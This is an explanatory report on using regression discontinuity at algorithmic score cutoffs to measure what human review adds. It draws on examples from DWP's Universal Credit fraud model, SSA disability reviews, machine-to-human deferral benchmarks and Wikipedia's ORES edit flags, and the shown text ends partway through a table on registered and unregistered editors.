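# Regression discontinuity at algorithmic score cutoffs: measuring the effect of human review

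## How a score cutoff can reveal the effect of human review

Regression discontinuity is a statistical method for estimating the effect of a treatment that people receive because a number crosses a fixed cutoff. If a scholarship goes to students above a certain mark, for example, researchers compare the students who barely qualified with those who barely missed. Thistlethwaite and Campbell introduced the design in educational psychology in 1960 to test causal claims when nobody had assigned the treatment at random. Organisations that use algorithms now routinely set such cutoffs. Software scores each case, and a case that passes the cutoff may be flagged on a caseworker's screen or reviewed by a person before the decision takes effect.

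Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs a system of this kind. People who claim Universal Credit, a state benefit, can request an advance on their first payment. In 2024/25, DWP provided new claimants with 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model estimates the probability that each request is fraudulent. According to the legal magazine Counsel, claimants whose risk score is above a threshold are flagged for staff review. According to the public record of the tool, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an employee looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines the request. The employee sees no risk rating and does not know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in randomly chosen requests as a control group, and reviewers find fraud about three times as often in the high-risk referrals as in the random ones.

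That ratio shows that the model flags riskier requests, but it doesn't measure the effect of review. The difference in risk also makes it misleading to compare fraud losses between reviewed and unreviewed requests. Suppose (the figures are invented, apart from the ratio of three) that 3% of ordinary requests and 9% of high-risk requests are fraudulent, and that reviewers catch half of the fraud they see. Fraudsters then collect on 4.5% of the reviewed requests and 3% of the unreviewed ones. Anyone who compares the two groups will conclude that review increases successful fraud, even though it halved successful fraud among the reviewed requests.

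A statistician would normally correct for this by comparing reviewed and unreviewed cases with the same score. A strict cutoff makes that comparison impossible, because either all cases with a given score are reviewed or none are. The alternative is to compare cases with nearly the same score on opposite sides of the cutoff.

### The jump at the cutoff

Each case has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if a person reviews it and Y(0) if nobody does. Y could be 1 when the final decision is wrong and 0 when it is right. The effect of review on that case is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can't observe this difference because each case is either reviewed or not, so they estimate the average effect over many cases.

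Write S for the score and c for the cutoff. In a sharp design, crossing the cutoff changes the treatment for every case: staff review all cases with S at or above c and none below. The quantity of interest is the average effect among cases exactly at the cutoff,

τ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = c],

where E stands for an average and the bar means "among cases with". The formula contains two potential outcomes, and the data contain only one per case. The bridge between them is the continuity assumption: plotted against the score, the average of Y(0) has no break at c, and neither does the average of Y(1). If that holds, and if there are cases close to the cutoff on both sides, then

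τ = (limit of E[Y | S = s] as s falls to c) − (limit of E[Y | S = s] as s rises to c).

The right-hand side is the jump in the average observed outcome at the cutoff. Cases just below the cutoff are all unreviewed and cases just above it are all reviewed, so the observed average follows the average of Y(0) as the score approaches c from below and the average of Y(1) as it approaches c from above. Cattaneo and Titiunik (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Designs*, credit this result to Hahn, Todd and van der Klaauw, who proved it in 2001.

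The continuity assumption allows riskier cases to have more errors, and the error rate to climb steeply with the score. It rules out only a sudden break at the value where the handling changes. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* (Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen, 2016) describes a limiting case. If the score were a random number between 0 and 10, and everyone with 5 or more got the treatment, the design would be a randomised trial, and all the patients on one side would be comparable with all those on the other. Real scores carry information, so only cases close to the cutoff are comparable. Among these, chance still plays a large part in which side a case falls on. The immune cell count that decides who gets HIV treatment, for example, varies with measurement error, exercise and smoking. An algorithm's score may likewise fall just above or below the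 cutoff because of a trivial detail in the file.

Data cannot prove the assumption, because nobody sees how the reviewed cases would have turned out without review. The assumption fails if people can change their scores enough to cross the cutoff, or if something else that affects the outcome changes at the same score.

The method also assumes that the outcome of one case does not depend on how other cases are treated. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption when applying the same theorem to systems where a score decides whether a model or a person gives the answer. The assumption is easy to overlook in an office with a queue, where flagged cases can take hours that staff would have spent on unflagged ones. If that happens, decisions below the cutoff get worse, and the jump overstates what review adds.

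### When a flag changes only the odds of review

Many real systems are not sharp. At DWP, staff also review the random control group, and other fraud controls pick out requests of their own, so some requests below the model's cutoff reach a person anyway. Elsewhere staff may be free to ignore a flag. Where crossing the cutoff changes only the probability of treatment, the design is fuzzy, and the usual estimand divides one jump by another:

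fuzzy effect = (jump in the average outcome at c) ÷ (jump in the probability of review at c).

In a hypothetical system, staff review 10% of cases just below the cutoff and 70% of cases just above it. The error rate of final decisions is 20% just below the cutoff and 14% just above it, so the effect of being flagged is 14 − 20 = −6 percentage points. Researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect, and estimating it requires only the continuity assumption. Being flagged raises the review rate by 60 percentage points, so the effect of review itself is −6 ÷ 0.60 = −10 percentage points.

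To see where the 10 comes from, sort 100 cases at the cutoff by what staff would do with and without a flag.

| Cases per 100 | Review without a flag | Review with a flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 always-takers | yes | yes |
| 60 compliers | no | yes |
| 30 never-takers | no | no |

The flag doesn't change whether 40 of these cases are reviewed. If a flag can affect the final decision only through review, all 6 avoided errors must come from the 60 compliers, the cases where crossing the cutoff changes whether they are reviewed. Six fewer errors in 60 cases lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points.

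That arithmetic depends on two conditions. The first is monotonicity, which means that a flag never causes a case to lose a review it would otherwise get. Cases that violate this condition are called defiers. They can arise if, for example, one team skips flagged files because it assumes another team has them. Suppose that out of every 100 cases, 65 are compliers, for whom review cuts errors by 8 points, and 5 are defiers, for whom it would cut errors by 40 points. The jump in review is still 60 points. When the flag appears, the compliers contribute 5.2 fewer errors and the defiers, who lose their review, contribute 2 more, so the ratio is about −5.3 points. Review cuts errors by at least 8 points for both groups, so the estimate lies outside the range of the true effects.

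The other condition, the exclusion restriction, is that crossing the cutoff must affect the outcome only through review. This fails when, in an example from Cattaneo and Titiunik, people change their behaviour merely because they learn of their assignment. In a review system, a caseworker might see the flag and decide more cautiously without opening the file. If that accounted for 2 of the 6 points, review would account for the other 4, and its effect on compliers would be 4 ÷ 0.60, or about 6.7 points, instead of 10. DWP's practice of hiding both the score and the source of the referral from reviewers helps prevent this.

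DWP's fairness assessment of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reports that when a reviewer approves a high-risk request, the advance reaches the claimant a median of one day later than it does for requests that no fraud control had marked as high risk. Whether this delay breaks the exclusion restriction depends on what "review" means. If it means the whole process, the delay is part of the effect being measured. If the question is what a person's *judgement* adds, the delay is a separate way for the cutoff to affect the claimant, and a study of missed rent or new debt would mix the two effects.

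The −6 is more useful to an agency deciding whether to keep its flag, because it measures the flag's effect given how staff actually respond to it. Oldenburg and colleagues note that policy analysts commonly take this view. The −10 is more useful to an agency deciding whether to *require* review near the cutoff, but it describes only compliers, and the 30 cases that staff leave alone even with a flag may be quite different. The data give the compliers' share and the average effect for them, but can't identify which individual cases are compliers.

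*A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, 2023) illustrates the division by reanalysing a Colombian subsidy for university tuition. Students with high exam marks qualified if their household's score on a wealth index fell on the poorer side of a cutoff. Nobody on the other side got the subsidy. About 62.5% of those who barely qualified took it up, and enrolment in higher education jumped at the cutoff from near 50% to about 77%, an estimated 26.9 percentage points. Dividing 0.269 by 0.625 gives 0.43, so the subsidy raised enrolment by about 43 percentage points among students who took it because they qualified.

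Both kinds of estimate are local effects, which means they hold for cases at the cutoff. Requests at the DWP cutoff have the lowest scores of those classed as high-risk. The most suspicious requests score far above it, so any claim about the effect of reviewing them requires further assumptions.

### Behaviour, errors and overrides

A jump at a cutoff can bear on three separate questions, and people who discuss human oversight tend to run them together. They are whether the flag changed what people did, whether review changed the final error rate, and whether the reviewers' overrides were correct. (An override is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation.)

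The easiest question to settle is whether the flag changed behaviour. The outcome is an action, such as opening a file, detaining a defendant or calling a doctor, and organisations usually record actions on both sides of the cutoff. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) call for evaluators to treat predictions, decisions and outcomes separately. They describe a large pilot from 2009 that gave randomly selected caseworkers a tool suggesting the best employment programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it, so even good suggestions could do little to help jobseekers. Even when a flag clearly changes behaviour, the change may not be an improvement. If a flag doubles the number of refusals, evaluators still have to find out whether the additional refusals were right.

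Estimating how review affects errors requires a measure of error that works the same way for cases above and below the cutoff. Many review systems, including DWP's, lack one. In *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament that DWP has no formal programme of random enquiries to measure the share of advance requests that are fraudulent. It infers the level from wider statistics, and for 2024/25 it estimated the value of fraud and error on advances at between £0 and £60 million. Schofield said that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests after review over three years, but the number of frauds that passed unreviewed just below the cutoff is unknown. Without that number, researchers cannot use the jump in rejections at the cutoff to calculate the jump in errors.

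The fall in errors is a net figure, so even a good measurement of it doesn't show how good the overrides were. If each decision is a yes or no, an override either corrects an error or creates one. The reviewers in the earlier example, who avoided 6 errors per 100 cases, may have overridden the system 6 times and been right every time. Or they may have overridden it 18 times, correcting 12 errors and making 6 new ones. The jump is −6 points in both cases. In the second, a third of the overrides did harm, and an agency that could tell the good overrides from the bad could avoid up to 12 errors per 100 cases instead of 6.

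Judging the overrides themselves requires an assessment of each case that doesn't come from the reviewer. DWP's published statistics count a referral as correct if the employee went on to deny the payment. This may be a sensible way to monitor the model, but it can't reveal reviewers' mistakes because it treats their decisions as correct.

At the US Social Security Administration (SSA), appeals provide something closer to an outside check on reviewers' reversals. By law, SSA must review at least half of the disability awards that state agencies make, before payment begins. It selects cases with a statistical model that looks for awards likely to contain errors. These reviewers check decisions made by people, not by an algorithm, but judging their reversals poses the same problem. In fiscal year 2024, according to SSA's *Annual Report on Social Security Pre-effectuation Reviews of Favorable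 State Disability Determinations*, staff reviewed 354,496 awards and sent 4.1% of them back for correction. The agency expects about 5,700 of these to become denials, but only about 3,140 (55%) to remain denials after all appeals. Counting all 5,700 as errors caught would therefore credit review with far more corrections than SSA expects to stand. A reversal that fails on appeal was not necessarily careless, however, because the appeal body can also be wrong and may see evidence that the reviewer lacked.

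### Estimating the jump

The formulas use limits at the cutoff, and hardly any cases have scores exactly there. Researchers have to work out the two limits from cases nearby, and the standard tool is local linear regression. It fits one straight line to the cases a little below the cutoff and another to the cases a little above, and reads off the gap between the two lines at c. In a single equation,

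Y = a + τA + b(S − c) + d(S − c)A + error,

where A is 1 for cases at or above the cutoff and 0 for the rest. The slope is b on the left and b + d on the right, and τ is the jump. Analysts usually give most weight to the cases nearest the cutoff, with the weight falling steadily to zero at the edge of the strip. They could instead fit one flexible curve to all the data on each side, and people once did, but Cattaneo and Titiunik advise against it for anything beyond drawing a picture. High-order curves behave erratically at their ends, and the ends are exactly where the estimate comes from.

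The analyst's most important choice is the bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which cases enter the estimate. A wide band includes many cases, which reduces noise, but a straight line may fit them badly. If the error rate curves upward toward the cutoff, the line will miss the true limit at the cutoff, and that error can look like an effect of review. A narrower band reduces this bias but adds noise. The common solution is a formula that estimates the bias and noise from the data and picks the bandwidth with the smallest expected squared error. Using a formula also keeps the analyst from trying ten bandwidths and publishing the one with the best result.

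A fuzzy design requires estimating two jumps, one in the outcome and one in take-up, and dividing the first by the second. When the goal is to estimate this ratio, Cattaneo and colleagues recommend using the same bandwidth for both jumps, so that the numerator and denominator describe the same cases. In the Colombian data, the separately chosen bandwidths were 9.0 points of the wealth index for enrolment and 18.5 for take-up. Using 9.0 for both changed the ratio only from 0.430 to 0.434.

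The choice of bandwidth creates a difficulty for confidence intervals. The formula tolerates some bias in exchange for less noise, and the textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, takes the bias to be zero. By Cattaneo and Titiunik's rough calculation, an interval that claims to cover the true effect 95% of the time may do so only about 80% of the time. The remedy is the robust bias-corrected interval. With V the estimated variance of the estimate, it replaces

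estimate ± 1.96 × √V

with

(estimate − estimated bias) ± 1.96 × √(V + W),

where W allows for the fact that the bias is itself an uncertain estimate. The interval is no longer centred on the estimate, which puzzles people who meet it for the first time. For the Colombian subsidy the ordinary interval runs from 0.368 to 0.501 and the robust one from 0.366 to 0.524.

A small jump in the review rate causes a worse problem, because the effect of review is the jump in the outcome divided by the jump in review. If a flag raises review from 10% to 70%, an error of one point in the outcome jump becomes an error of 1.7 points in the effect of review. If it raises review from 10% to 12%, the same error becomes 50 points. Cattaneo and colleagues therefore recommend checking the jump in treatment (here, review) first. They suggest estimating the ratio only if the F-statistic for that jump, a measure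 of how clearly it stands out from the noise, is at least 20, double the usual rule of thumb for methods of this type. Below that level, only the effect of the flag is worth reporting, though it is an interesting finding about the agency if a flag barely changes who gets reviewed.

Some researchers assume more than continuity. They treat the side of the cutoff on which a case falls as good as random within a small, often tiny, window. They can then compare plain averages, which helps when there are few cases, or when the score takes only whole numbers and the nearest cases are a full step apart. Cattaneo and colleagues tried this on the 119 Colombian students within 0.13 points of the cutoff and estimated the subsidy's effect at 0.30 instead of 0.43. Both methods indicate that the subsidy raised enrolment, but the size of the effect is less certain than either estimate alone suggests.

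### Checking the design

Researchers cannot test the continuity assumption directly, but they can check its consequences. In a fuzzy design, these checks should compare cases on either side of the cutoff, not reviewed cases with unreviewed ones. Reviewed and unreviewed cases are expected to differ, for the same reasons that invalidated the comparison at the start.

The density test, which McCrary proposed in 2008, looks for an abrupt change in the number of cases at the cutoff. A caseworker who knows the cutoff and dislikes the paperwork that a flag brings might re-enter a client's answers until the flag goes away. Cases would then pile up just below the cutoff and go missing just above it, and the ones that moved are unlikely to be typical. The test found no sign of this for the Colombian subsidy (p = 0.42). Cattaneo and Titiunik stress that a smooth count is neither necessary nor sufficient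 for a valid design. If as many cases move up as move down, the count stays smooth while the mix of cases changes. If the test detects manipulation, researchers may still be able to use the data to put bounds on the effect.

Checking covariate balance can reveal some problems that the density test misses. The analyst uses the same method as for the real outcome to estimate the jump at the cutoff in characteristics fixed before the algorithm produced its score, such as age or family size. A flag cannot change anyone's age, so a clear jump in age means that the people on the two sides already differed. The same check can be applied to later outcomes that the treatment could not have affected. Ludwig and Miller, studying the American preschool programme Head Start, found no jump in children's deaths from causes that the programme could not plausibly affect. In small samples, the absence of a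 clear jump is only weak evidence of balance, because noise can obscure a real imbalance. Cattaneo and Titiunik suggest that it may be better to treat the groups as different until the data show they are similar. If a design fails these checks, adding the unbalanced characteristics to the regression as controls does not fix it.

Placebo cutoffs are false cutoffs placed where nothing about the handling changes. If similar jumps appear there, the jump at the real cutoff is probably due to the curve or to noise. Each placebo test should use cases from only one side of the real cutoff, or the true effect will distort the comparison. Cattaneo and colleagues apply this check to US Senate elections, where they estimate that a party that narrowly wins a seat gains an advantage of roughly 10 points from holding it. At false cutoffs one point to either side of a tie, the estimates were 2.3 and −0.3,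 and neither was distinguishable from zero. To see whether a result holds, researchers also commonly drop the cases closest to the real cutoff, where any manipulation is most likely, and try other bandwidths.

A design can pass nearly all of these checks and still fail to isolate the effect of review. Suppose an agency uses a single cutoff to trigger a caseworker review, a hold on the payment and a warning letter to the claimant. People just above and just below the cutoff would still have similar ages and histories, the number of people at each score would still change smoothly across the cutoff, and the false cutoffs would still show no jump. The jump at the actual cutoff would be real, but it would be the combined effect of all three actions. To rule this out, a researcher has to read the agency's operating rules and talk to the people who apply them.

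## Deferral from machine to human: benchmarks where both answers are known

An agency that studies its own cutoff sees only one of each case's two potential outcomes, so it can't check whether the jump matches the true effect. Developers of *deferring systems*, in which a model answers most cases and passes the rest to a person, can see both outcomes. Their datasets of images and texts include a person's answer and the correct answer for every item, and they can run the model on all of them. Palomba and colleagues used such datasets to compute the effect of deferral for each case. They then estimated the effect at the cutoff as if the model's answers on the deferred cases were missing.

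### How a deferring system decides who answers

A deferring system consists of a model f, a human h and a rule that chooses between them. The rule usually relies on a *reject score*, an estimate of whether the human is more likely than the model to be right about a case. The human answers cases that score at or above a cutoff, and the model's answer stands for the rest. Developers often set the cutoff by choosing the *coverage*, the share of cases that the model keeps. Higher coverage requires a higher cutoff. At 90% coverage, the 10% of cases with the highest scores go to the human.

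*Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) gives a good theoretical reason to use a cutoff. It proves that total error is lowest if the human gets every case for which the model's expected error exceeds the human's by more than a fixed threshold. With unlimited human capacity the threshold is zero, so the human gets all the cases on which the human should do better. If people can handle only a limited share, the threshold may have to be higher, and some cases stay with the model even though a person would do better on them. Nobody knows the expected errors exactly, so real reject scores are approximations, and some are crude. Selective Prediction, a common method, uses only the model's uncertainty and does not consider whether the human would do better.

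The person here replaces the model, whereas a DWP reviewer examines a request that the model has flagged. Otherwise the parts correspond to those of a sharp design:

| Regression discontinuity | Deferring system |
| --- | --- |
| Score | Reject score |
| Cutoff | Reject score at which the human takes over |
| Treatment | The human answers instead of the model |
| Outcome Y | 1 if the final answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong |
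| Y(0) | Whether the model's answer is correct |
| Y(1) | Whether the human's answer is correct |

The outcome is now a correct answer rather than an error, so a positive effect means that the human does better than the model.

### With and without the model's answers

Suppose the operator runs the model on every case and stores its answers, including those on cases that a person then decides. For a deferred case, both potential outcomes are now known. The effect of deferral on that case is +1 if the human is right and the model wrong, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. This requires no continuity assumption and no bandwidth. Averaging over all the deferred cases gives the average effect on deferred cases, which has a simple relation to the figure that developers usually report:

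accuracy of the system − accuracy of the model alone = share of cases deferred × average effect on deferred cases.

The equation holds because the system and the model give different answers only on deferred cases. A gain of 4 points could come from deferring 10% of cases with an average benefit of 40 points, or from deferring 80% with an average benefit of 5. Overall accuracy can't distinguish between these, so Palomba and colleagues object to the usual practice of reporting it alone.

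The model's answers on deferred cases are often unavailable. The operator may pay for each use of the model, or may refuse to show an outside auditor answers that never took effect. A hospital that hands some of its diagnoses to a model has a related problem. It wants to know what the model changed, but it has no doctors' diagnoses for the patients the model handled. In each case the evaluator has human answers only above the cutoff and model answers only below it. As in any sharp design, the evaluator can then estimate only the effect at the cutoff, and only under the continuity assumption. The effect of handing cases to the model is the effect of deferring them to a human with the opposite sign.

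### What the tests found

Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems on one synthetic dataset of 50,000 cases and four real datasets. The real datasets contained photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (10,000), images of galaxies (10,000), tweets that might contain hate speech (25,000) and chest X-rays that might show an opacity in the lungs (4,400). They trained each system on 70% of a dataset, used 10% to set cutoffs for nine levels of coverage from 10% to 90%, and measured the effects on the remaining 20%. Some of the hundreds of estimates would look significant by chance, so they required a p-value below 0.000075.

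The synthetic data follow a recipe from Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, which divides the cases into two regions. In one, a model can learn the correct answer from the features of a case. In the other, the features are no help and a model can only guess, but the simulated human still gets most answers right. The most accurate of the seven systems, Asymmetric SoftMax, produced these results:

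| Coverage | Accuracy of the system | Average effect on deferred cases | Effect at the cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 84.6% | +19.9 points | −35.6 points |
| 30% | 87.6% | +26.9 points | −34.4 points |
| 40% | 90.0% | +35.3 points | −34.5 points (not significant) |
| 50% | 89.2% | +40.6 points | +28.8 points (not significant) |
| 60% | 85.3% | +40.6 points | +48.5 points |

At 20% coverage, the human does much better than the model on the deferred cases as a whole but much worse at the cutoff. Out of 100 cases, the system defers 80, and the human gets about 16 more of these right than the model would (80 × 0.199). At 40% coverage, the system would defer only the 60 cases with the highest scores, and the human gets about 21 more of those right (60 × 0.353). The human must therefore get about 5 fewer right on the other 20 cases, whose scores are just above the 20% coverage cutoff,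 which makes the human about 26 percentage points worse than the model on them.

An evaluator who knew only the jump might conclude that deferral does harm and switch it off, which would lower accuracy from 84.6% to 68.9%, the model's accuracy alone. Someone who looked only at the average might be satisfied with the current system and miss the 5-point gain available from deferring fewer cases.

The average is a poor guide to where to set the cutoff. It is 40.6 points at both 50% and 60% coverage, although the system is almost 4 points less accurate at 60%. The jump of +48.5 points at 60% coverage is more informative because it shows that people should get more of the cases.

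On the four real datasets, only 13 of roughly 240 estimated jumps at the cutoff passed the significance threshold, partly because there were few cases. The X-ray test set has about 880 images, and the local regression relies on those near the cutoff. For a system called Realizable Surrogate at 50% coverage, the average effect on deferred X-rays was 14.0 points, with a p-value of about two in a billion. The estimated effect at the cutoff was nearly as large, 12.5 points, but its p-value was 0.125. That implies a standard error of about 8 points, so a jump would have had to exceed 30 points to pass the threshold.

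The other reason is that the true jump was often small. On the photographs, the best system was right 97.7% or 97.8% of the time at 60%, 70% and 80% coverage. Shifting a fifth of all cases from human to model hardly changed accuracy, so the two must do about equally well on those cases, and the true jump there must be small. Deferral was still useful, because at 80% coverage the human beat the model by 20 points on the photographs that the system deferred.

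Ten of the 13 significant effects came from the galaxy images, and all ten were negative. The direction is plausible because the "human" was a single volunteer who was right 74% of the time, while the models alone were right about 84% of the time. The sizes are less trustworthy, because false cutoffs also produced significant jumps and, for the best system, the density test failed at most cutoffs. It failed because the system had given a great many galaxies nearly the same score, not because anyone had manipulated the scores. Images with almost the same score could therefore be very different. The synthetic scores bunch in a similar way from 70% coverage upward, so the table above stops at 60%.

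### Why the jump should vanish at the best cutoff

Suppose an operator lowers the cutoff slightly, so that an additional share m of all cases goes to the human. These cases have scores at the cutoff, so the human's advantage on them is the local effect τ. The accuracy of the whole system therefore changes by τ × m. Rearranging gives

τ = change in the system's accuracy ÷ change in the share of cases that the human answers.

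*Non-parametric Causal Inference in Dynamic Thresholding Designs* (Ghosh and Wager, 2025) proves that this holds in the limit for any sharp design whose scores and potential outcomes don't depend on where the cutoff is. The synthetic results fit it fairly well. Going from 30% to 20% coverage sends another 10% of cases to the human and lowers accuracy by 3.0 points. Dividing the change in accuracy by the added share of cases gives −0.30, or −30 points per case, while the estimated jumps at the two coverage levels were −34.4 and −35.6 points.

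The operator can raise accuracy by lowering the cutoff if τ is positive, or by raising it if τ is negative. At the most accurate cutoff, τ must therefore be zero, unless the best policy is to defer everything or nothing. An evaluator who finds no jump may be looking at a well-placed cutoff, where the human and the model are equally good on marginal cases but the human may be far better on cases with higher scores. At 40% coverage, the most accurate setting tested, the estimated jump was not significant, yet deferral added about 21 correct answers per 100 cases.

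A null result doesn't prove that the cutoff is well placed, because the jump would also be zero if the human and the model were equally accurate at every score. In that case, deferral would not improve accuracy at any cutoff. To tell the two situations apart, an evaluator needs the model's answers on deferred cases or results from other cutoffs.

Palomba and colleagues treat the non-significant effects at 40% and 50% coverage as the null result the theory predicts. This seems generous, because neither estimate is close to zero (−34.5 and +28.8 points). The change of sign is better evidence, because it suggests the effect rises steeply through zero somewhere between the two settings. On data like these, an operator could set the cutoff slightly away from the best value, lose less than a point of accuracy, and still see a large jump.

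The jump should be zero only if human time is free. Suppose the time spent on each human answer is valued at λ correct answers. Ghosh and Wager show that lowering the cutoff is then worthwhile only when τ is greater than λ. At the best cutoff, the jump equals λ. For example, an agency willing to do ten reviews to prevent one error should aim for a jump of 10 percentage points. A limit on staff capacity has the same effect, since it raises the threshold in the theorem of Okati and colleagues above zero. If reviewers are expensive or overstretched, a precisely estimated jump of zero therefore suggests that they are getting too many cases near the cutoff. That is a reason to move the cutoff but doesn't justify abolishing review.

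### People may change with the cases they get

These benchmarks use recorded human answers, so an annotator's answer to an image is the same whatever other images the system defers. Mozannar and colleagues explicitly model the human as a fixed predictor. Real reviewers' answers may vary with the other cases they are sent.

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, asked 226 people to sort 150 galaxy images each into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw 50% smooth galaxies, another 90% and the third 10%, all drawn from the same pool of images. People correctly identified 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the images were smooth, 62% when 90% were, and 79% when 10% were. An exploratory analysis suggests that people distrusted long runs of the same answer and switched when they shouldn't have. The participants were paid online volunteers who got no feedback, and trained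 staff may react differently.

Deferring systems can easily produce such lopsided sets. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of tweet rare in the training data, its share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about 90%. Moving a cutoff can also change the mix, which can change how accurate people are on *all* the deferred cases. Ghosh and Wager's formula assumes this doesn't happen. The jump still measures the human's advantage at the current cutoff and mix of cases, but predictions based on it may be wrong when the cutoff moves. Suppose people answer 20 of every 100 cases, and the operator sends them 4 more, on which they are 10 percentage points more accurate than the model. This adds 0.4 correct answers. If the new mix makes people 2 points less accurate on the original 20, they lose 0.4 correct answers there, which cancels the gain.

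### Keeping the model's answers

An organisation that uses a deferring system can avoid much of this uncertainty by running the model on every case and keeping its answers, even where a person decides. Once the correct answers are known, it can compare the human and the model on each deferred case, and separately for different groups of people. On the X-rays, with Realizable Surrogate at 80% coverage, deferral raised accuracy by 26.2 points for the deferred images of men and 14.5 points for those of women. The estimate for women is positive, and the reported p-values imply that the gap of 12 points has a standard error of about 7, so Palomba and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the system benefits male patients but not female ones because only the men's figure is significant.

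The model's answer should be logged but not shown to the reviewer. Mozannar and colleagues cite evidence that people who get a model's answer as a second opinion rely on it too much when it is wrong. A reviewer who has seen the answer also can't give an independent judgement to compare with it.

If running the model on every deferred case costs too much, a random sample is enough. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) studies models that withhold their answers on some cases. If a model always withholds its answer on a certain kind of case, no amount of data can show how well it would have done there. If every case has at least a small chance of getting an answer, researchers can estimate the model's accuracy across all cases. Palomba and colleagues reject this approach for deferring systems because it would be impractical or unethical to decide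 at random which cases a person sees. But an operator could run the model on a random one in twenty deferred cases without showing the person its answers, and leave every decision with the person.

An owner who won't release individual answers can still give an auditor three figures: the accuracy of the whole system, the accuracy of the model alone, and the share of cases deferred. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by the third gives the average effect of deferral on accuracy in the deferred cases.

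A log of model answers doesn't include the correct answers. In the X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, the correct answer could come from a consensus of three or more radiologists, and the human answer from a radiologist outside that group. Few agencies have anything similar. A benefits office that pays every unflagged claim doesn't need a log to know the machine's answer to a flagged claim, because it would have paid the claim without the flag. It is harder for the office to find out whether that payment would have been correct.

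The log also contains no human answers for the cases the model kept. To find out whether people would do better on those cases, an operator has to send reviewers a random sample from below the cutoff, much as DWP adds randomly chosen requests to its reviewers' caseload.

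## Flagged edits on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has no answer key like those in the benchmarks, but it records its volunteers' actions in detail. Anyone can edit an article or *revert* an edit by restoring an earlier version of the page. Volunteers called patrollers look for vandalism and mistakes on the Recent Changes page, a running list of new edits. *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness* (TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker, 2021) studies what patrollers do when software marks some of those edits as suspicious.

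### The score and its three cutoffs

The score comes from ORES, a machine-learning service that estimates the probability that an edit is damaging. Its developers trained it partly on edits that volunteers had labelled without seeing who made them, and partly on edits by established editors, which they assumed were harmless. RCFilters, a feature of Recent Changes, turns the score into coloured flags: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging". During the study, patrollers had to switch on RCFilters in their preferences, and it hid the yellow flags by default. A flagged edit stays in the article until somebody reverts it.

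A low cutoff catches more damage but also flags more good edits. In *ORES*, Halfaker and Geiger (2019), two of the service's developers, give an example from English Wikipedia. With a cutoff of about 0.3, the flags catch 75% of damaging edits and patrollers can skip 88% of all edits, but only about a fifth of the flagged edits are damaging. The red flag has a much higher cutoff, so it is usually right but misses more damage.

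The cutoffs differ between languages, and they changed whenever engineers released a new version of the model. TeBlunthuis and colleagues used server logs to work out which cutoffs applied when each edit was made, and they used the score ORES gave the edit at the time. They think it unlikely that many editors wrote their edits to stay under a cutoff.

The data cover 23 language editions from January 2019 to March 2020. The design is sharp, because every edit above a cutoff gets the flag. The researchers left out edits made by bots and kept those with scores within 0.03 of a cutoff: 14.2 million edits around the yellow cutoff, 2.3 million around the orange and 0.4 million around the red. From these they drew a weighted sample and fitted the model

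log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b(S − c) + τA + d(S − c)A,

where p is the probability that someone other than the editor reverts the edit within 48 hours, A is 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it, and a takes a different value for each language edition. This is the local regression from the start of the report, again with separate slopes, but with the log odds of a revert on the left-hand side. The flag multiplies the odds of a revert by e^τ.

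The researchers estimated the model with Bayesian methods, which combine the data with a mild prior assumption about plausible values. They did this because patrollers in some editions revert nearly every edit above the red cutoff, and ordinary logistic regression fails when an outcome is that predictable. Their bandwidth is less well justified, because they used 0.03 at every cutoff instead of calculating it from the data with the usual formula.

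### Patrollers respond to the flags

The model gives these revert rates for English Wikipedia, with 95% credible intervals:

| Flag | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff | Jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% | about 12 points |
| Orange | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% | about 22 points |
| Red | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81.0% | about 7 points |

The orange flag has the largest effect in percentage points, but the yellow flag has the largest effect on the odds of a revert, multiplying them by about 3.4, compared with 2.7 for orange and 1.5 for red. The red flag can't add many reverts because patrollers revert nearly three-quarters of such edits without it. The yellow flag's effect is surprisingly large, given that RCFilters hides the flag by default. One possible reason is that it takes only one patroller who has switched the flag on to revert an edit.

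These estimates measure the effect of flagging an edit, not of reviewing it. To estimate the effect of review, we would divide the jump in the revert rate at the cutoff by the jump in the review rate. We can't measure the second jump because Wikipedia records who reverted an edit but not who looked at it and left it alone. Some of the jump in the revert rate may also reflect flagged edits being reverted sooner, because an edit reverted on the third day counts as not reverted.

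Having three cutoffs gives three local effects instead of one, which is some help with extrapolation.

### Registered and unregistered editors

Patrollers can also see who made an edit. During the study, Recent Changes showed an IP address instead of a username for people who weren't logged in, and a red link for registered editors who had no user page (a profile). Both are common among newcomers, and one guide to Wikipedia advises patrollers to "consider the source". TeBlunthuis and colleagues call editors *overprofiled* if such clues bring them more scrutiny than they deserve. Flags might reduce this unfairness if they direct patrollers to damage by other editors.

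| Cutoff and group | Revert rate just below | Revert rate just above | Jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yellow, unregistered | 13.5% | 19.2% | 5.7 points |
| Yellow, registered | 4.6% | 14.3% | 9.7 points |
| Orange, unregistered | 33.5% | 50.2% | 16.7 points |
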